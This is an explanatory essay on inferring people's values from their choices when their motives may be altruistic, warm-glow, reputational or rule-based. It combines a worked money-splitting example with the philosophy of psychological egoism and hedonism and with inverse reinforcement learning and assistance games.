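# Inferring what people value from their choices when their motives may be selfish or altruistic

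## One choice and several possible motives

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists try to work out what people value from what they choose. This is fairly simple when a choice affects only the person who makes it. Someone who keeps taking the scenic road over the fast one presumably likes the scenery. It gets harder when the choice also affects somebody else, because people may help others out of care for them, to feel good or look good, or from a sense of duty. Philosophers have argued about these motives at least since Plato, and the question now also matters to engineers who build software that learns what its users want from what they do.

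In a simple example, Ana has to choose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. Under option X, she gets 6 dollars and the stranger gets 2. Under option Y, she gets 4 and the stranger gets 5. She picks Y, which costs her 2 dollars and gives the stranger 3 dollars more. There are at least four possible explanations for her choice.

She may care how the stranger does. Her *altruism weight*, λ, is the number by which she multiplies the stranger's dollars before adding them to her own. X is worth 6 + 2λ to her and Y is worth 4 + 5λ, so she prefers Y whenever λ is above 2/3. A λ of zero would make her selfish, and a negative λ would make her spiteful. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) uses a model of this kind, which separates a person's concern for others from their *intrinsic reward*, the value they place on their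 own outcomes.

Ana may instead give because giving feels good to her. Economists call this a *warm glow*, a private benefit from the act of giving, whatever its effect on the recipient. If the warm glow from picking Y rather than X is worth more than 2 dollars to her, she is better off picking Y even if λ is zero.

She may also want other people to see her as generous. If looking generous is worth more than 2 dollars to her, she will choose Y even if she doesn't care about the stranger's gain and gets no warm glow from giving.

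Perhaps Ana is following a rule of sharing rather than adding anything up. The rule is never to take the larger share when dividing something with another person. Only Y keeps this rule, so she chooses Y.

### Changing the situation

An observer could learn more about which of these motives Ana has by changing the situation, but not by watching her repeatedly choose Y over X. Suppose someone else promises to top the stranger up to 5 dollars whatever Ana does. The stranger now ends up with 5 dollars either way, while Ana gets 6 from X and 4 from Y. Since 6 + 5λ is larger than 4 + 5λ for every λ, an altruist switches to X. Someone who gives for the warm glow may stay with Y, because she can still do the giving herself.

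Suppose there is no longer a promise and nobody can ever find out what Ana chose. She then takes X if her motive was reputation, but has no reason to change her choice if she had any of the other three motives.

The glow and the rule still predict the same behaviour in both situations, but a higher price can distinguish them. If Y left Ana with only 1 dollar and the stranger's 5 were unchanged, giving would cost her 5 dollars instead of 2. A glow worth 3 dollars to her would no longer be enough to make her give, but if she followed a rule without exceptions, she would give at any price.

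| Why Ana picked Y | Stranger gets 5 whatever she does | Nobody can see | Y leaves her only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the stranger (λ above 2/3) | X | Y | Y only if λ is above 5/3 |
| Warm glow worth more than 2 | Y, if the glow comes from giving itself | Y | Y only if the glow is worth more than 5 |
| Reputation worth more than 2 | Y, if onlookers still admire it | X | Y only if the reputation is worth more than 5 |
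| Follows the rule of sharing | Y | Y | Y |

The table treats each motive separately, but real people probably mix them. With a glow worth *g* and a reputation worth *r*, Ana picks Y in the original situation when 3λ + *g* + *r* is more than 2. Neither a λ of 1/3 nor a glow of 1.5 is enough alone, but the two together are. If someone then guarantees the stranger's 5 dollars, this Ana switches to X, because the glow alone is too small. An observer who sees the switch can conclude that she would not have picked Y without concern for the stranger, but not that this concern was her only motive.

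Ana's motive matters to a helper, human or software, who must choose between X and Y for her while she is away. If Ana is altruistic, the helper should pick Y, or X if someone else is already looking after the stranger, and should look for cheaper ways of getting the money to them. If she wants the glow, a gift that someone else makes in her absence costs 2 dollars and may produce no glow, so the helper should leave the decision to her or take X. If she wants a good reputation, Y makes sense where other people will see it and credit her. If she is following a rule, she wants Y even when it is expensive, assuming her rule covers what others do in her name.

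The helper may well not know which of these Anas it works for. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to be an altruist with λ = 1 or someone with no concern for the stranger and a glow worth 3. If the helper quietly picks Y for her, the result is worth 9 to the altruist but only 4 to the other Ana, who gets no glow from a choice she didn't make. The average is 6.5. If it quietly picks X, the result is worth 8 to the altruist and 6 to the other Ana, an average of 7. So when the helper chooses for her, it does better on average with X, even though Ana would pick Y herself in both cases. Leaving the decision to her is better still, because the result is then worth 9 or 7, an average of 8.

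In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposes building this sort of uncertainty into AI systems. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and ultimately learns about them from human behaviour. Russell and his colleagues formalise this as an *assistance game*, in which the machine begins with a probability for each thing the person might want and revises those probabilities as the two interact. Such a machine will generally defer to the person, much as Ana's helper does best to wait for her.

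### What egoism and altruism claim

Philosophers sort motives by asking what a person wants for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains this through a chain of practical reasoning, in which a desire and a belief together produce a further desire. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is the bar on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. This is an *instrumental desire*, a desire someone has because they believe satisfying it will lead to something else they want. The chain cannot run in a circle or go back forever, so it must start with an *ultimate desire*, a desire for something for its own sake.

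Ana's choice could come from either of two motives. She may want to feel good and believe that giving the stranger 5 dollars will make her feel good, so she wants the stranger to have the money. Or she may want the stranger to have it because she wants the stranger to be better off. Her desire for the stranger to have the money is sincere in both cases, but in the first it depends on her desire to feel good.

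*Psychological egoism* is the claim that all of a person's ultimate desires are for their own good. *Psychological hedonism* is the form of egoism that says people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. *Psychological altruism* is the claim that people sometimes have an ultimate desire for another's well-being. An egoist can agree that people want to help others, but holds that they want this only as a means to their own good. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, Pam saves Jim from a burning office building. The egoist accepts that she wanted to save him, but says she ultimately wanted to enjoy feeling like a hero or to avoid reproach for leaving him, whether or not she was aware of it.

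Egoism is a claim about every ultimate desire, so one counterexample refutes it, while one true case is enough to establish altruism. Both could be false. Suppose Ana's desire to keep her rule of sharing is ultimate, meaning that she wants to do her duty for no further reason. That desire is not for anyone's well-being in particular, whether hers or the stranger's. If everyone's helpful acts came from desires like this one, egoism would be false, but this would not support altruism.

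The warm glow fits hedonism. Reputation fits egoism, though perhaps not hedonism, since someone might want a good name for its own sake and not for the pleasure of having it. A high altruism weight λ means that the stranger's dollars count heavily in Ana's choices, but she may want the stranger to have them for the stranger's sake or for some further purpose of her own. Many social scientists are content to leave that question open. The Stanford entry describes a usage that the reviewers Clavien and Chapuisat label "preference altruism". In this sense, an act is altruistic if it comes from a preference for improving others' welfare at some sacrifice to oneself, even when that preference is instrumental.

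Two other ideas share these names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines *ethical egoism* as the view that a person morally ought to do whatever maximises her self-interest, because it does so. This view is about how people should act, so it is compatible with any view about how they do act. An ethical egoist could believe that Ana gave out of pure kindness and that she was wrong to do it.

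Biologists use "altruism" for behaviour that requires no motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when it benefits other organisms at a cost to itself, with costs and benefits measured in reproductive fitness, or expected number of offspring. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for members of their group that failed to feed that night. Sterile worker ants spend their lives tending a queen's young and leave no offspring, so they are extreme altruists in this sense, although they presumably have no thoughts about anybody's welfare. A human mother may want her child to do well purely for the child's sake, which is psychological altruism. But helping her child typically raises her own fitness, so a biologist would not count the help as altruistic. We therefore can't determine what Ana wants from facts about how helping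 evolved.

### Choice, preference and well-being

Ana's *choice* is what she did. Her *preference* is how she ranks the options, and economists call a ranking that they infer from a person's choices a *revealed preference*. Her *well-being* is how well her life goes for her. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists of. Some say satisfied desires, others say pleasure, and others say things such as knowledge and virtue, which they think are good for a person whether she wants them or not.

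The three do not always match. Ana may prefer X and pick Y by mistake. She may also prefer Y, pick it, and be worse off, for example if she keeps to her rule and gets nothing back for the 2 dollars. The economist Amartya Sen emphasized this possibility in his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*. Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* that the essay distinguishes narrow self-interest from two other motives, sympathy and commitment. The blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's example of torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture makes your own life better as well. If the knowledge leaves you no worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you act from commitment.

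If self-interest is just the satisfaction of all one's preferences, then Ana served her own interest because she did what she most wanted. But this definition makes egoism trivially true, since no observation could count against it. The *Egoism* entry illustrates the problem with two soldiers, one who throws himself on a grenade to save the people around him and another who pushes somebody else onto it. Both do what they most want, so under this definition they are equally selfish.

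### Working back from choices to values

Machine-learning researchers usually talk about rewards where philosophers talk about desires. A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or actions, and researchers model an agent as trying to maximise the total. In chess the rule is easy to write down: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. But it isn't clear what rule to write for cleaning a table or dividing money with a stranger. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Economists use a closely related method, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and used the result to improve route quality by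 16 to 24 percent.

A simpler system could copy Ana, learning to pick Y whenever it faced X and Y without inferring why she did. But if somebody guaranteed the stranger's 5 dollars, the right choice would depend on why she had picked Y, and her past choices include no such case to copy. An inferred reward function gives an answer in a new situation, but whether that answer is right depends on whether the function captures her reason.

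People are also inconsistent, and an observer who assumed perfect choosers would have to give up the first time Ana picked X. The usual remedy is a model of noisy choice. The probability that a person picks an option is proportional to e raised to the power β times the option's value, so that with two options

P(Y) = e^(β × value of Y) / [e^(β × value of X) + e^(β × value of Y)]

Here β is the *consistency parameter*, which measures how reliably the person picks the option they value more. At β = 0, Ana is equally likely to choose any option. As Jeon, Milli and Dragan explain in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a perfectly rational chooser is the limit as β grows without bound. Between these extremes, Ana might choose any option, but she is more likely to choose the ones she values more. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement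 Learning* (2024), describe this as a form of noisy optimality.

In the economists' explanation of the noise, which Rawat and Rust set out, the person makes no mistakes by their own standards and only looks random because they respond to things the observer can't see. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) derives the same formula by assuming that the person perceives the value of each option with some error. The two explanations lead to the same predictions, but a helper would want to know which is true, because it should correct Ana's occasional X if it is a slip but not if she had a reason for it that day.

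The formula lets us use a choice as evidence about motives. Set β to 1. If Ana is altruistic, with λ = 1, Y is worth 9 to her and X is worth 8, so she picks Y with probability 0.73. If she is selfish, with λ = 0 and no other motive, the probability is 0.12. She is thus about six times as likely to pick Y if she is altruistic as if she is selfish. But if she has λ = 0 and a glow worth 3, she also values Y at 1 more than X and picks it with probability 0.73. No number of further choices between X and Y will distinguish this case from altruism. Statisticians would say that λ is not *identifiable* from such data, meaning that no amount of it would fix λ uniquely. Reward functions in general have the same problem, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover the exact one.

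The guaranteed 5 dollars breaks the tie between the altruist and the Ana with the glow. The altruist's probability of picking Y falls to 0.12, while that of the Ana with the glow stays at 0.73, so a single Y in that situation now favours the glow by about six to one. An observer can learn this only if their model includes a glow. If the model contains only λ, Y is worth 2 dollars less than X under the guarantee for any value of λ, and the observer must attribute Ana's choice of Y to noise. Such a model is *misspecified*, meaning that its assumptions exclude the process that produced the data.

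## Psychological egoism and hedonism

An egoist who watched Ana give up 2 dollars would ask what she got in return. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself". He reasoned that giving is voluntary, and that the object of every voluntary act is some good to the person who does it. According to Hobbes, a giver may hope for friendship or service, a reputation for charity, relief from the pain of compassion, or a reward in heaven.

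It isn't obvious what Hobbes means by a person's own good. Elsewhere in the book, he writes that people call "good" whatever they desire, and he defines benevolence as the desire of good to another. Together, these passages might mean only that Ana wants what she wants, which could include the stranger's gain. But Hobbes also argues that nobody can give up the right to resist a killer, because nobody could be aiming at any good to himself by doing so. That argument fails if a man's own good includes anything he wants, since he might want to die for somebody else. So Hobbes needs the stronger claim that people seek only benefits to themselves. His account of pity is also more than a definition, since evidence could show it to be wrong. He thinks we grieve at another's misfortune because we imagine it happening to us, and that people who feel safest from a misfortune therefore pity it least.

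Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, narrowed the good that people seek to pleasure and the avoidance of pain. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he argues that every act can be traced back through a chain of motives to some expected pleasure or pain. If a fire breaks out next door, for example, you run out of your house because you fear that it will spread. The fire and the fear are both motives, but they move you only because of the pain you would feel if you burned.

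Neither man argues for his view at much length. Later writers have supplied several arguments, and the weaknesses differ from one to the next.

### Getting pleasure and aiming at it

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was supposedly arguing that everyone acts from self-interest when he stopped to save some piglets from drowning. His companion thought Lincoln had just refuted himself. Lincoln replied that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left them. The argument behind this reply goes as follows:

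1. People act on their own desires.
2. Satisfying a desire gives satisfaction to the person who has it.
3. So people always act for the sake of their own satisfaction.

The word "satisfaction" changes meaning in the argument. A desire is satisfied when the desired thing happens, whether or not anyone feels anything. If a woman wants her grandchildren to prosper after her death, her desire can be satisfied without giving her any pleasure. Even when pleasure does follow, the premises don't establish that the person acted to get it.

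In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), the English bishop Joseph Butler grants that a man's love of his neighbour is his own affection and that the pleasure of acting on it is his own pleasure. He argues that if this were enough to make the act self-love, every act would be self-love, and we would need new words to distinguish coolly calculating one's advantage from ruining oneself for a friend.

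Butler also tried to turn the pleasure of helping against the egoist:

1. People enjoy some things and not others. They enjoy eating food, for example, but not swallowing a stone.
2. This is because they have an appetite for food and none for stones.
3. So pleasure in a thing presupposes a desire for that thing.
4. So people desire things other than pleasure.

The philosopher C. D. Broad thought Butler's argument had refuted the theory. Elliott Sober, a philosopher, and David Sloan Wilson, a biologist, disagree because the argument doesn't establish which desires are ultimate. Someone may want food because she wants pleasure and believes food will provide it. When she eats and enjoys the food, she has desired it, as Butler says she must, but the desire was instrumental. Butler could reply that pleasure presupposes an *ultimate* desire for the thing enjoyed, but egoists deny that. Egoists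 can also question his second premise, because some things please us before we desire them. A baby presumably enjoys its first taste of sugar without having wanted sugar.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism*, an egoist can reply that the pleasure of helping might come from a desire for power, which a person satisfies by being the one who helps. So Butler doesn't refute egoism, but he does show that Ana's good feeling after choosing Y is poor evidence that she chose Y to get it. She might feel good because she wanted the stranger to be better off and now he is.

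Mark Mercer's "weak psychological egoism" (2001) comes close to conceding this. In Mercer's view, people who act intentionally always expect to serve some self-regarding end, but they need not be acting in order to serve it. He appeals to introspection and to the idea that we can't make sense of an action until we see what the agent expected to gain from it. Introspection is weak support, because psychologists have found that people often can't report their own motives reliably, and many people who look inward report concern for others. The second appeal is also weak, because "she saw that the stranger would be better off" seems to explain Ana's choice. If that needs further explanation, it is unclear why "she saw that she would enjoy it" doesn't need one too. Mercer's thesis is also compatible with psychological altruism, since Ana could ultimately want the stranger to do well and also expect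 to feel good about it.

### Hidden motives, incentives and simplicity

Egoists can also point out that kind acts often have selfish motives. Someone returns a wallet to avoid feeling guilty, or thanks a host to avoid seeming rude. If we keep finding self-interest when we examine kind acts closely, we should also expect it in the ones we haven't examined.

This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but egoism has to hold for every act, including a soldier's throwing himself on a grenade. An egoist may say that the soldier couldn't have lived with the guilt of holding back. That may be true of some soldiers, but we have no reason to think it is true of all of them. The guilt also needs explaining, since a man who cared neither about his comrades nor about doing right would seem to have little to feel guilty about. The egoist's best answer is that guilt can be a trained reaction, like a flinch,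 which hurts whether or not the person cares about anything beyond himself. This is possible, but the soldier's act gives no evidence for it.

Gregory Kavka defends a weaker view, "predominant egoism", on which people act unselfishly only rarely, and then mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others is large, or when the beneficiaries are family, friends or favourite causes. This view allows exceptions, so the soldier is not a counterexample to it, and it is more plausible than strict egoism. But accepting it means accepting that psychological altruism is true.

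Governments, employers and parents all use rewards and punishments, and egoists argue that these work because people seek their own benefit. But altruists respond to incentives too. With an altruism weight of 1, Ana picks Y when it leaves her 4 dollars but not when it leaves her only 1. With a weight of 1/3, she would normally choose X, but would switch to Y if paid 2 dollars to do so. The success of incentives shows that people care about themselves, which is compatible with altruism.

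Rewarding people for helping also sometimes fails to make them help more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes studies by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which very young children helped an adult without any reward. There is some evidence that rewarding such children reduces their own motivation to help. This doesn't settle what the children ultimately wanted, because an egoist could say that the reward spoiled a game they had been enjoying.

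A more theoretical argument for egoism is that it is simpler, because it explains all behaviour with one kind of ultimate desire, while altruism needs at least two. But simplicity favours a theory only when its rival explains the evidence equally well, and it isn't clear that egoism is simpler. A mother who ultimately wants her child to be well needs no further motive to look after the child. If she ultimately wants pleasure, she must also believe that looking after the child will give her more of it than anything else she could do. Egoism therefore needs fewer kinds of ultimate desire but adds a belief to the explanation of each act of kindness. David Hume, writing about egoism, blamed the "love of simplicity" for much false reasoning in philosophy.

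### Desires that people learn through reward

The most interesting argument for egoism is about how people come to care for others:

1. Babies start out wanting only things for themselves, such as food and warmth.
2. They come to want good things for others because adults reward them for kindness and punish them for cruelty.
3. A desire that someone learned through reward remains a means to reward.
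4. So people want good things for others only as a means to their own good.

Michael Slote gave a version of this in 1964, drawing on the behaviourist psychology of the time. The theory he described predicts that a person's desire to help would die out if all the rewards that support it stopped. Slote claimed only that there was some reason to think the theory might be true, and he later seems to have rejected egoism. Psychologists have since largely abandoned behaviourism.

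The second premise is doubtful as a claim about all concern for others. Warneken and Tomasello found that 14-month-old children spontaneously help people who seem to need it, and that is early to have learned that helping others benefits the helper. An egoist could reply that children are born believing this, though it would be strange if such a belief were innate.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which the *Egoism* entry rejects. The soldier might never have wanted to save others if caring for them had not once been good for him, but what he wants now is to save them. William James made a similar point about a steamship, which burns coal on its voyage but does not sail in order to burn coal. To defend the premise, egoists would have to show that desires for other people's good soon fade once they stop benefiting the person who has them, and nobody has shown this.

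Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, build on this distinction between what a desire is for and where it came from. They call a desire's origin egoistic if the desire comes from a mechanism that evolved only because it increased its owner's reproductive success. Their main example is learning from reward, which even sea slugs do. The origin is altruistic if the mechanism evolved at least partly because it increased the reproductive success of others, as with an inborn urge to soothe a crying baby. They call someone with an ultimate desire for another's good a *classical* altruist if that desire does not have an egoistic origin, and a *nonclassical* altruist if it does.

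They offer soldiers as a plausible example of nonclassical altruism. Training and combat, with their rewards, punishments and bonding, teach soldiers to care about their comrades. The soldiers come to want their comrades to do well, much as family members do for one another, although the desire has a different source.

Piccinini and Schulz also explain why evolution might have produced both kinds. Pure egoists have to work out each time whether helping will benefit them, and they usually lack the information. An inborn desire to help avoids this calculation where helping is reliably useful, as with one's own needy children. If the usefulness of helping depends on local conditions, such as whether neighbours return favours, it is better to learn whom to help and then simply want to help them. Piccinini and Schulz don't regard this evolutionary argument as conclusive. But their account also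 raises a difficulty for the view that reward explains all concern for others, because reward can only strengthen a desire that has already occurred, so the first desire to help must have come from somewhere else.

Their word "egoistic" can mislead, because it describes why a learning mechanism evolved, not what anyone was trying to get. A child who comes to care about strangers after being praised for sharing did not necessarily share to get praise.

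The origin of a desire doesn't seem to matter to what a person values now. Suppose one Ana was born caring about strangers and another learned to care because her parents praised her for it. If both now have an ultimate desire for the stranger's good and an altruism weight of 1, both prefer Y, and a helper choosing for either today has the same reason to pick Y.

The origin of Ana's concern may still matter for predicting what she will want next year. If her concern depends on continuing praise, it could fade when she moves to a city where nobody praises her. Piccinini and Schulz expect desires learned through such encouragement to last long after it stops, but they present this as a prediction for others to test.

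Even if Ana keeps giving without praise, she might just be acting out of habit. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* discusses work by Gęsiarz and Crockett, who argue that one of the brain's decision systems repeats actions that were rewarded in the past, even when no reward is now available. An observer could test for this by seeing whether Ana's giving adapts. If she wants the stranger to do well, she should stop paying for Y once someone else has guaranteed his 5 dollars, but she may continue if she picks Y only out of habit.

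Piccinini and Schulz suggest that the difference between egoism and altruism matters less for ethics than people usually think, since even a desire for another's good can come from a selfish mechanism. They admit that this would need much more argument. The inference seems weak to me, because it works only if we admire kind people for where their desires come from. Many of us admire them for what they care about and what they are willing to give up for it.

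### Could anything count against egoism?

When Ana gives in public, an egoist may say she wants a good reputation. If she also gives in secret, the egoist may say she wants a warm glow. If she gives up far more than a warm glow seems worth to her, the egoist may say she is avoiding terrible guilt. The philosopher Joel Feinberg complained that egoists who argue like this never tell us what they would count as unselfish behaviour. If nothing would count, their theory is true only because of how they use the word "selfish".

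Some egoists have invited the complaint, as Bentham does when he writes that any effort to throw off the rule of pleasure and pain will only "demonstrate and confirm it".

Psychological egoism becomes empty if the egoist can assign a new private benefit to each situation. Suppose Ana chooses Y whenever its private benefit to her is larger than its cost. She picks Y at a cost of 2 dollars, so the egoist puts the benefit at 3. In another situation, Y would also cost her 2 dollars but she picks X, so the egoist puts the benefit at 1. Then she picks Y at a cost of 5 dollars, and the egoist puts the benefit at 6. This method can fit any series of choices, so it can't predict the next one.

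Egoists have three answers to the objection that their theory can't be tested. The first is that an untestable theory might still be true. The second is that altruism is at least as hard to refute, because it allows both selfish and unselfish motives. The third and best answer is that egoism rules out any ultimate desire for something other than one's own good. Such desires may be hard to detect, which limits the evidence about egoism but does not make the theory meaningless.

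I think a fair verdict has to separate the thesis from the way people defend it.

A psychological egoist must name Ana's reward before she chooses if we are to check the claim, because a reward named only afterward doesn't predict what she will do next. For example, if she is after reputation, she should pick X when nobody can find out. Psychologists have tested egoistic explanations of helping in this way, one at a time.

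### What hedonism adds

Hedonists say the reward is pleasure or relief from pain, which makes their view easier to test and refute than egoism in general. Someone who wants posthumous fame for its own sake might still fit egoism but doesn't fit hedonism, because she won't be alive to enjoy it.

The best-known challenge to hedonism is a thought experiment that Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. A user would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing that she was really making friends or writing a great novel. If people ultimately wanted only pleasure, anyone who believed that the machine offered more of it would plug in. Many people say they would refuse, so they apparently want something else as well. This counts against hedonism but not against every form of egoism, because they may want real friends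 and real achievements for themselves.

A hedonist can reply that people don't trust the machine, or that they are just attached to the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested the second idea in 2010 by asking people to imagine that they had been living in such a machine and could now leave. Many chose to stay, which suggests that at least some of the reluctance to plug in comes from a preference for the familiar.

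The hedonist can also say that people refuse to plug in to escape the unpleasant feeling they get from thinking about it. But in Bentham's example of the fire, fear makes you leave because you expect pain if you stay. People who refuse the machine expect more pleasure inside it, so their unease must be about something other than their future feelings. This unease may cause them to refuse even if relieving it is not what they want.

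Ana could face a smaller version of the machine. Under a new option Z, she keeps 6 dollars and the stranger gets 2, but she will forget choosing it and believe that he got 5. If she picked Y only because she enjoys thinking that he is well off, she should prefer Z, which gives her the same pleasure and 2 dollars more. If she is an altruist with a weight of 1, Z is worth 8 to her and Y is worth 9, so she should still pick Y.

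Carolyn Morillo defended hedonism in 1990 using brain research, mostly on rats. She argued that the "reward center", which drives action, is also the "pleasure center", and concluded that the basic reward behind action is pleasure. She admitted that this was highly speculative.

Later work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues undermined the first step. They measured how much rats liked a taste by watching their faces, since rats lick their lips at sweet things and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals in the brain, stopped seeking food but still licked their lips when they tasted sugar. Other experiments increased rats' drive to get food without making them seem to like it more. So an animal's drive to get something can change without a change in how much it likes it. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder concluded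 that the reward centre is distinct from the pleasure centre, though it can activate the pleasure centre indirectly.

This removes Morillo's evidence for hedonism but doesn't quite refute the theory. The "wanting" in these experiments is a pull towards food. A hedonist could say that people's considered desires still aim at pleasure, even if such pulls sometimes interfere, but hedonism would then no longer explain everything people do.

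### What a kind act would reveal if egoism were true

If egoism is true and Ana knows what she is choosing, an observer can infer from her choice of Y that she expected it to bring her private benefits worth more than 2 dollars, but still has to find out what those benefits are.

Changing the audience would help to reveal a concern for reputation, and guaranteeing the stranger's 5 dollars would help to reveal a glow from giving. The relief from compassion on Hobbes's list is harder to detect. Suppose the thought of the stranger getting only 2 dollars distresses Ana, and avoiding this distress is worth 3 dollars to her. X is then worth 3 dollars to her and Y is worth 4, so she picks Y, even in secret. She switches to X if someone guarantees the stranger's 5 dollars, or if Y would leave her with only 1. An altruist with a weight of 1 makes the same choices as Ana in all four situations.

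To tell the two motives apart, the observer could offer Ana an easy distraction from thinking about the stranger. If she only wants to avoid distress, she can take X and the distraction, which together are worth 6 to her. If she is altruistic, she still prefers Y, because the distraction doesn't help the stranger.

If hedonism is true, choices alone may still not be enough to show what a person values. Berridge's results suggest that how strongly an option attracts a person can differ from how much she enjoys it. An observer who wanted to know what pleases Ana would also need evidence such as what she reports feeling afterwards.

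Hobbes warned that inferring people's intentions from their actions, without comparing them with our own and considering the circumstances, is "to decipher without a key". Such mistakes can be serious because the same private reward can lead to kindness in one situation and cruelty in another. In one of Bentham's examples, a man who wants a woman's affection does everything he can to make her happy, and in another he poisons her enemy for the same reason. An observer who had seen only his efforts to make her happy might conclude that he was kind, and would not expect the poisoning.

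## Altruism, duty and other motives beyond self-interest

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described a mother who ruins her health nursing her sick child and dies of grief when the child dies. He asked what interest of her own she could have been pursuing. People seem to feel friendship, compassion and gratitude, and Hume argued that we should take these feelings at face value until somebody shows that they are really forms of self-love. He thought every attempt to show this had failed.

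This puts the burden of proof on egoists, but they can answer that the mother wanted to escape the pain of watching her child suffer, and that she didn't succeed. To make a stronger case, altruists need to explain how somebody else's good can move a person to act.

### How another person's good can move someone

Hume's own explanation starts from sympathy, which in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) means a process by which feelings spread from one person to another. Ana sees the stranger's disappointed face and forms an idea of what he feels, and the idea becomes so vivid that she begins to feel disappointed herself. This alone doesn't make her care about him, because she could get rid of the unpleasant feeling by looking away. Hume therefore adds that human nature joins love for a person to a desire for that person's happiness, though he thinks we could have been made without this connection.

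Adam Smith begins *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by observing that even very selfish people take an interest in how others fare. Smith writes that other people's happiness is necessary to a man, "though he derives nothing from it except the pleasure of seeing it". A hedonist will reply that this pleasure is the man's motive. But Smith has a better argument later in the book, against Hobbes's view that we pity people because we imagine their misfortune happening to us. When Smith consoles a man who has lost his only son, he imagines being that man, rather than how he would feel if he had a son who died. Similarly, a man can feel for a woman in labour, although he knows he will never suffer her pains.

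Fear for oneself can't explain these examples, so they count against Hobbes's account of pity. They don't refute egoism, because the man who feels for the woman in labour might help her to end his own unpleasant feeling.

Thomas Nagel tried to do without such feelings. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he argues that another person's need can itself be a reason to act. One of his examples involves a gouty toe:

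1. If a stranger is standing on your gouty toe, you don't just want him to move. You think he has a reason to move.
2. His reason is that somebody is in pain. It doesn't depend on the pain being yours, because you are only one person among many.
3. So when you are standing on somebody else's toe, his pain gives you a reason to move.
4. Seeing that you have a reason can be enough to make you act on it.

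Nagel thinks that someone who makes the complaint but rejects the third step fails to see other people as fully real. He compares altruism with prudence. If you are going to live in Italy next year, you have a reason to learn Italian now, even if you don't want to speak it today. You can act on that reason because you recognise that next year will be as real as today.

Nagel can accept that Ana wants the stranger to have the money. In his view, she may want this simply because she sees that the stranger would be better off, without any earlier desire. Philosophers in Hume's tradition object that a belief can't produce a desire on its own, so Ana must already have cared about him. People who believe in altruism don't have to settle this disagreement, because on both accounts Ana wants the stranger's good for its own sake, which makes her desire ultimate.

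Egoists can reject Nagel's second step by saying that each person's pain gives a reason only to that person. Nagel later accepted that some reasons apply only to the person whose concerns are at stake. His argument is about whether altruism is possible, so it can't show how often people act on altruistic reasons, or whether Ana did.

### Wanting to be the one who helps

Ana's desire may be about herself as well as the stranger, since she may want to be the one who gives him the money. Sober and Wilson put desires like this in a category of their own, neither egoistic nor altruistic. The philosopher Joshua May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, argues that many of them do belong on one side or the other. He gives three examples, and in each of them the desire is ultimate:

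- Milhouse wants to steal a kiss from Lisa and doesn't care whether she likes it.
- Nate sees Brenda trapped under a car and immediately wants to save her himself, although other people are around.
- Liz wants to have a game of tennis that she and her friend Tracy both enjoy.

May sorts these desires by their *essential beneficiaries*, the people who have to benefit for the desire to be satisfied. Milhouse is the only essential beneficiary of his desire, so it is egoistic. Brenda is the only essential beneficiary of Nate's desire, so it is altruistic even though it refers to him. Liz's desire is satisfied only if both she and Tracy benefit from their game. May counts this desire as altruistic too, but his argument against egoism relies only on the weaker claim that it isn't egoistic.

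A desire is altruistic only if another person's benefit is part of what is desired, and not just a condition for getting it. If Milhouse wanted to enjoy kissing Lisa, and could do so only if she enjoyed it too, he would have a reason to please her, but his desire would still be egoistic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Stephen Stich and his colleagues find it hard to say whether the desire to be the one who relieves a friend's suffering is egoistic or altruistic. They conclude that both concepts are somewhat vague.

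If May is right, Ana's choice is harder to interpret when somebody else guarantees the stranger's 5 dollars. If she ultimately wants him to benefit from a gift of hers, she may keep picking Y under the guarantee, just as she would if she wanted a warm glow. Her choice shows that she cares who does the giving, but not that she is an egoist.

A variant of option Z could separate these two motives. Ana again keeps 6 dollars while the stranger gets 2, but now she will falsely remember giving him 5 herself. If she wants only the glow, she should take the offer. If she wants him to benefit from her gift, and cares about that more than 2 dollars, she should turn it down.

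May also uses his definition against an egoistic explanation that Sober and Wilson proposed for some experiments on empathy. They suggested that people who feel for someone in need become sad in a particular way, and know that not just any pleasant experience will cure it. But if Ana ultimately wants to feel better *through the stranger's being better off*, his benefit is part of what she wants, as Tracy's is part of what Liz wants, so her desire isn't egoistic. An egoist could reply that Ana wants only to stop feeling sad, and believes that nothing except helping him will work. In that case, she might not help him if she stopped believing this.

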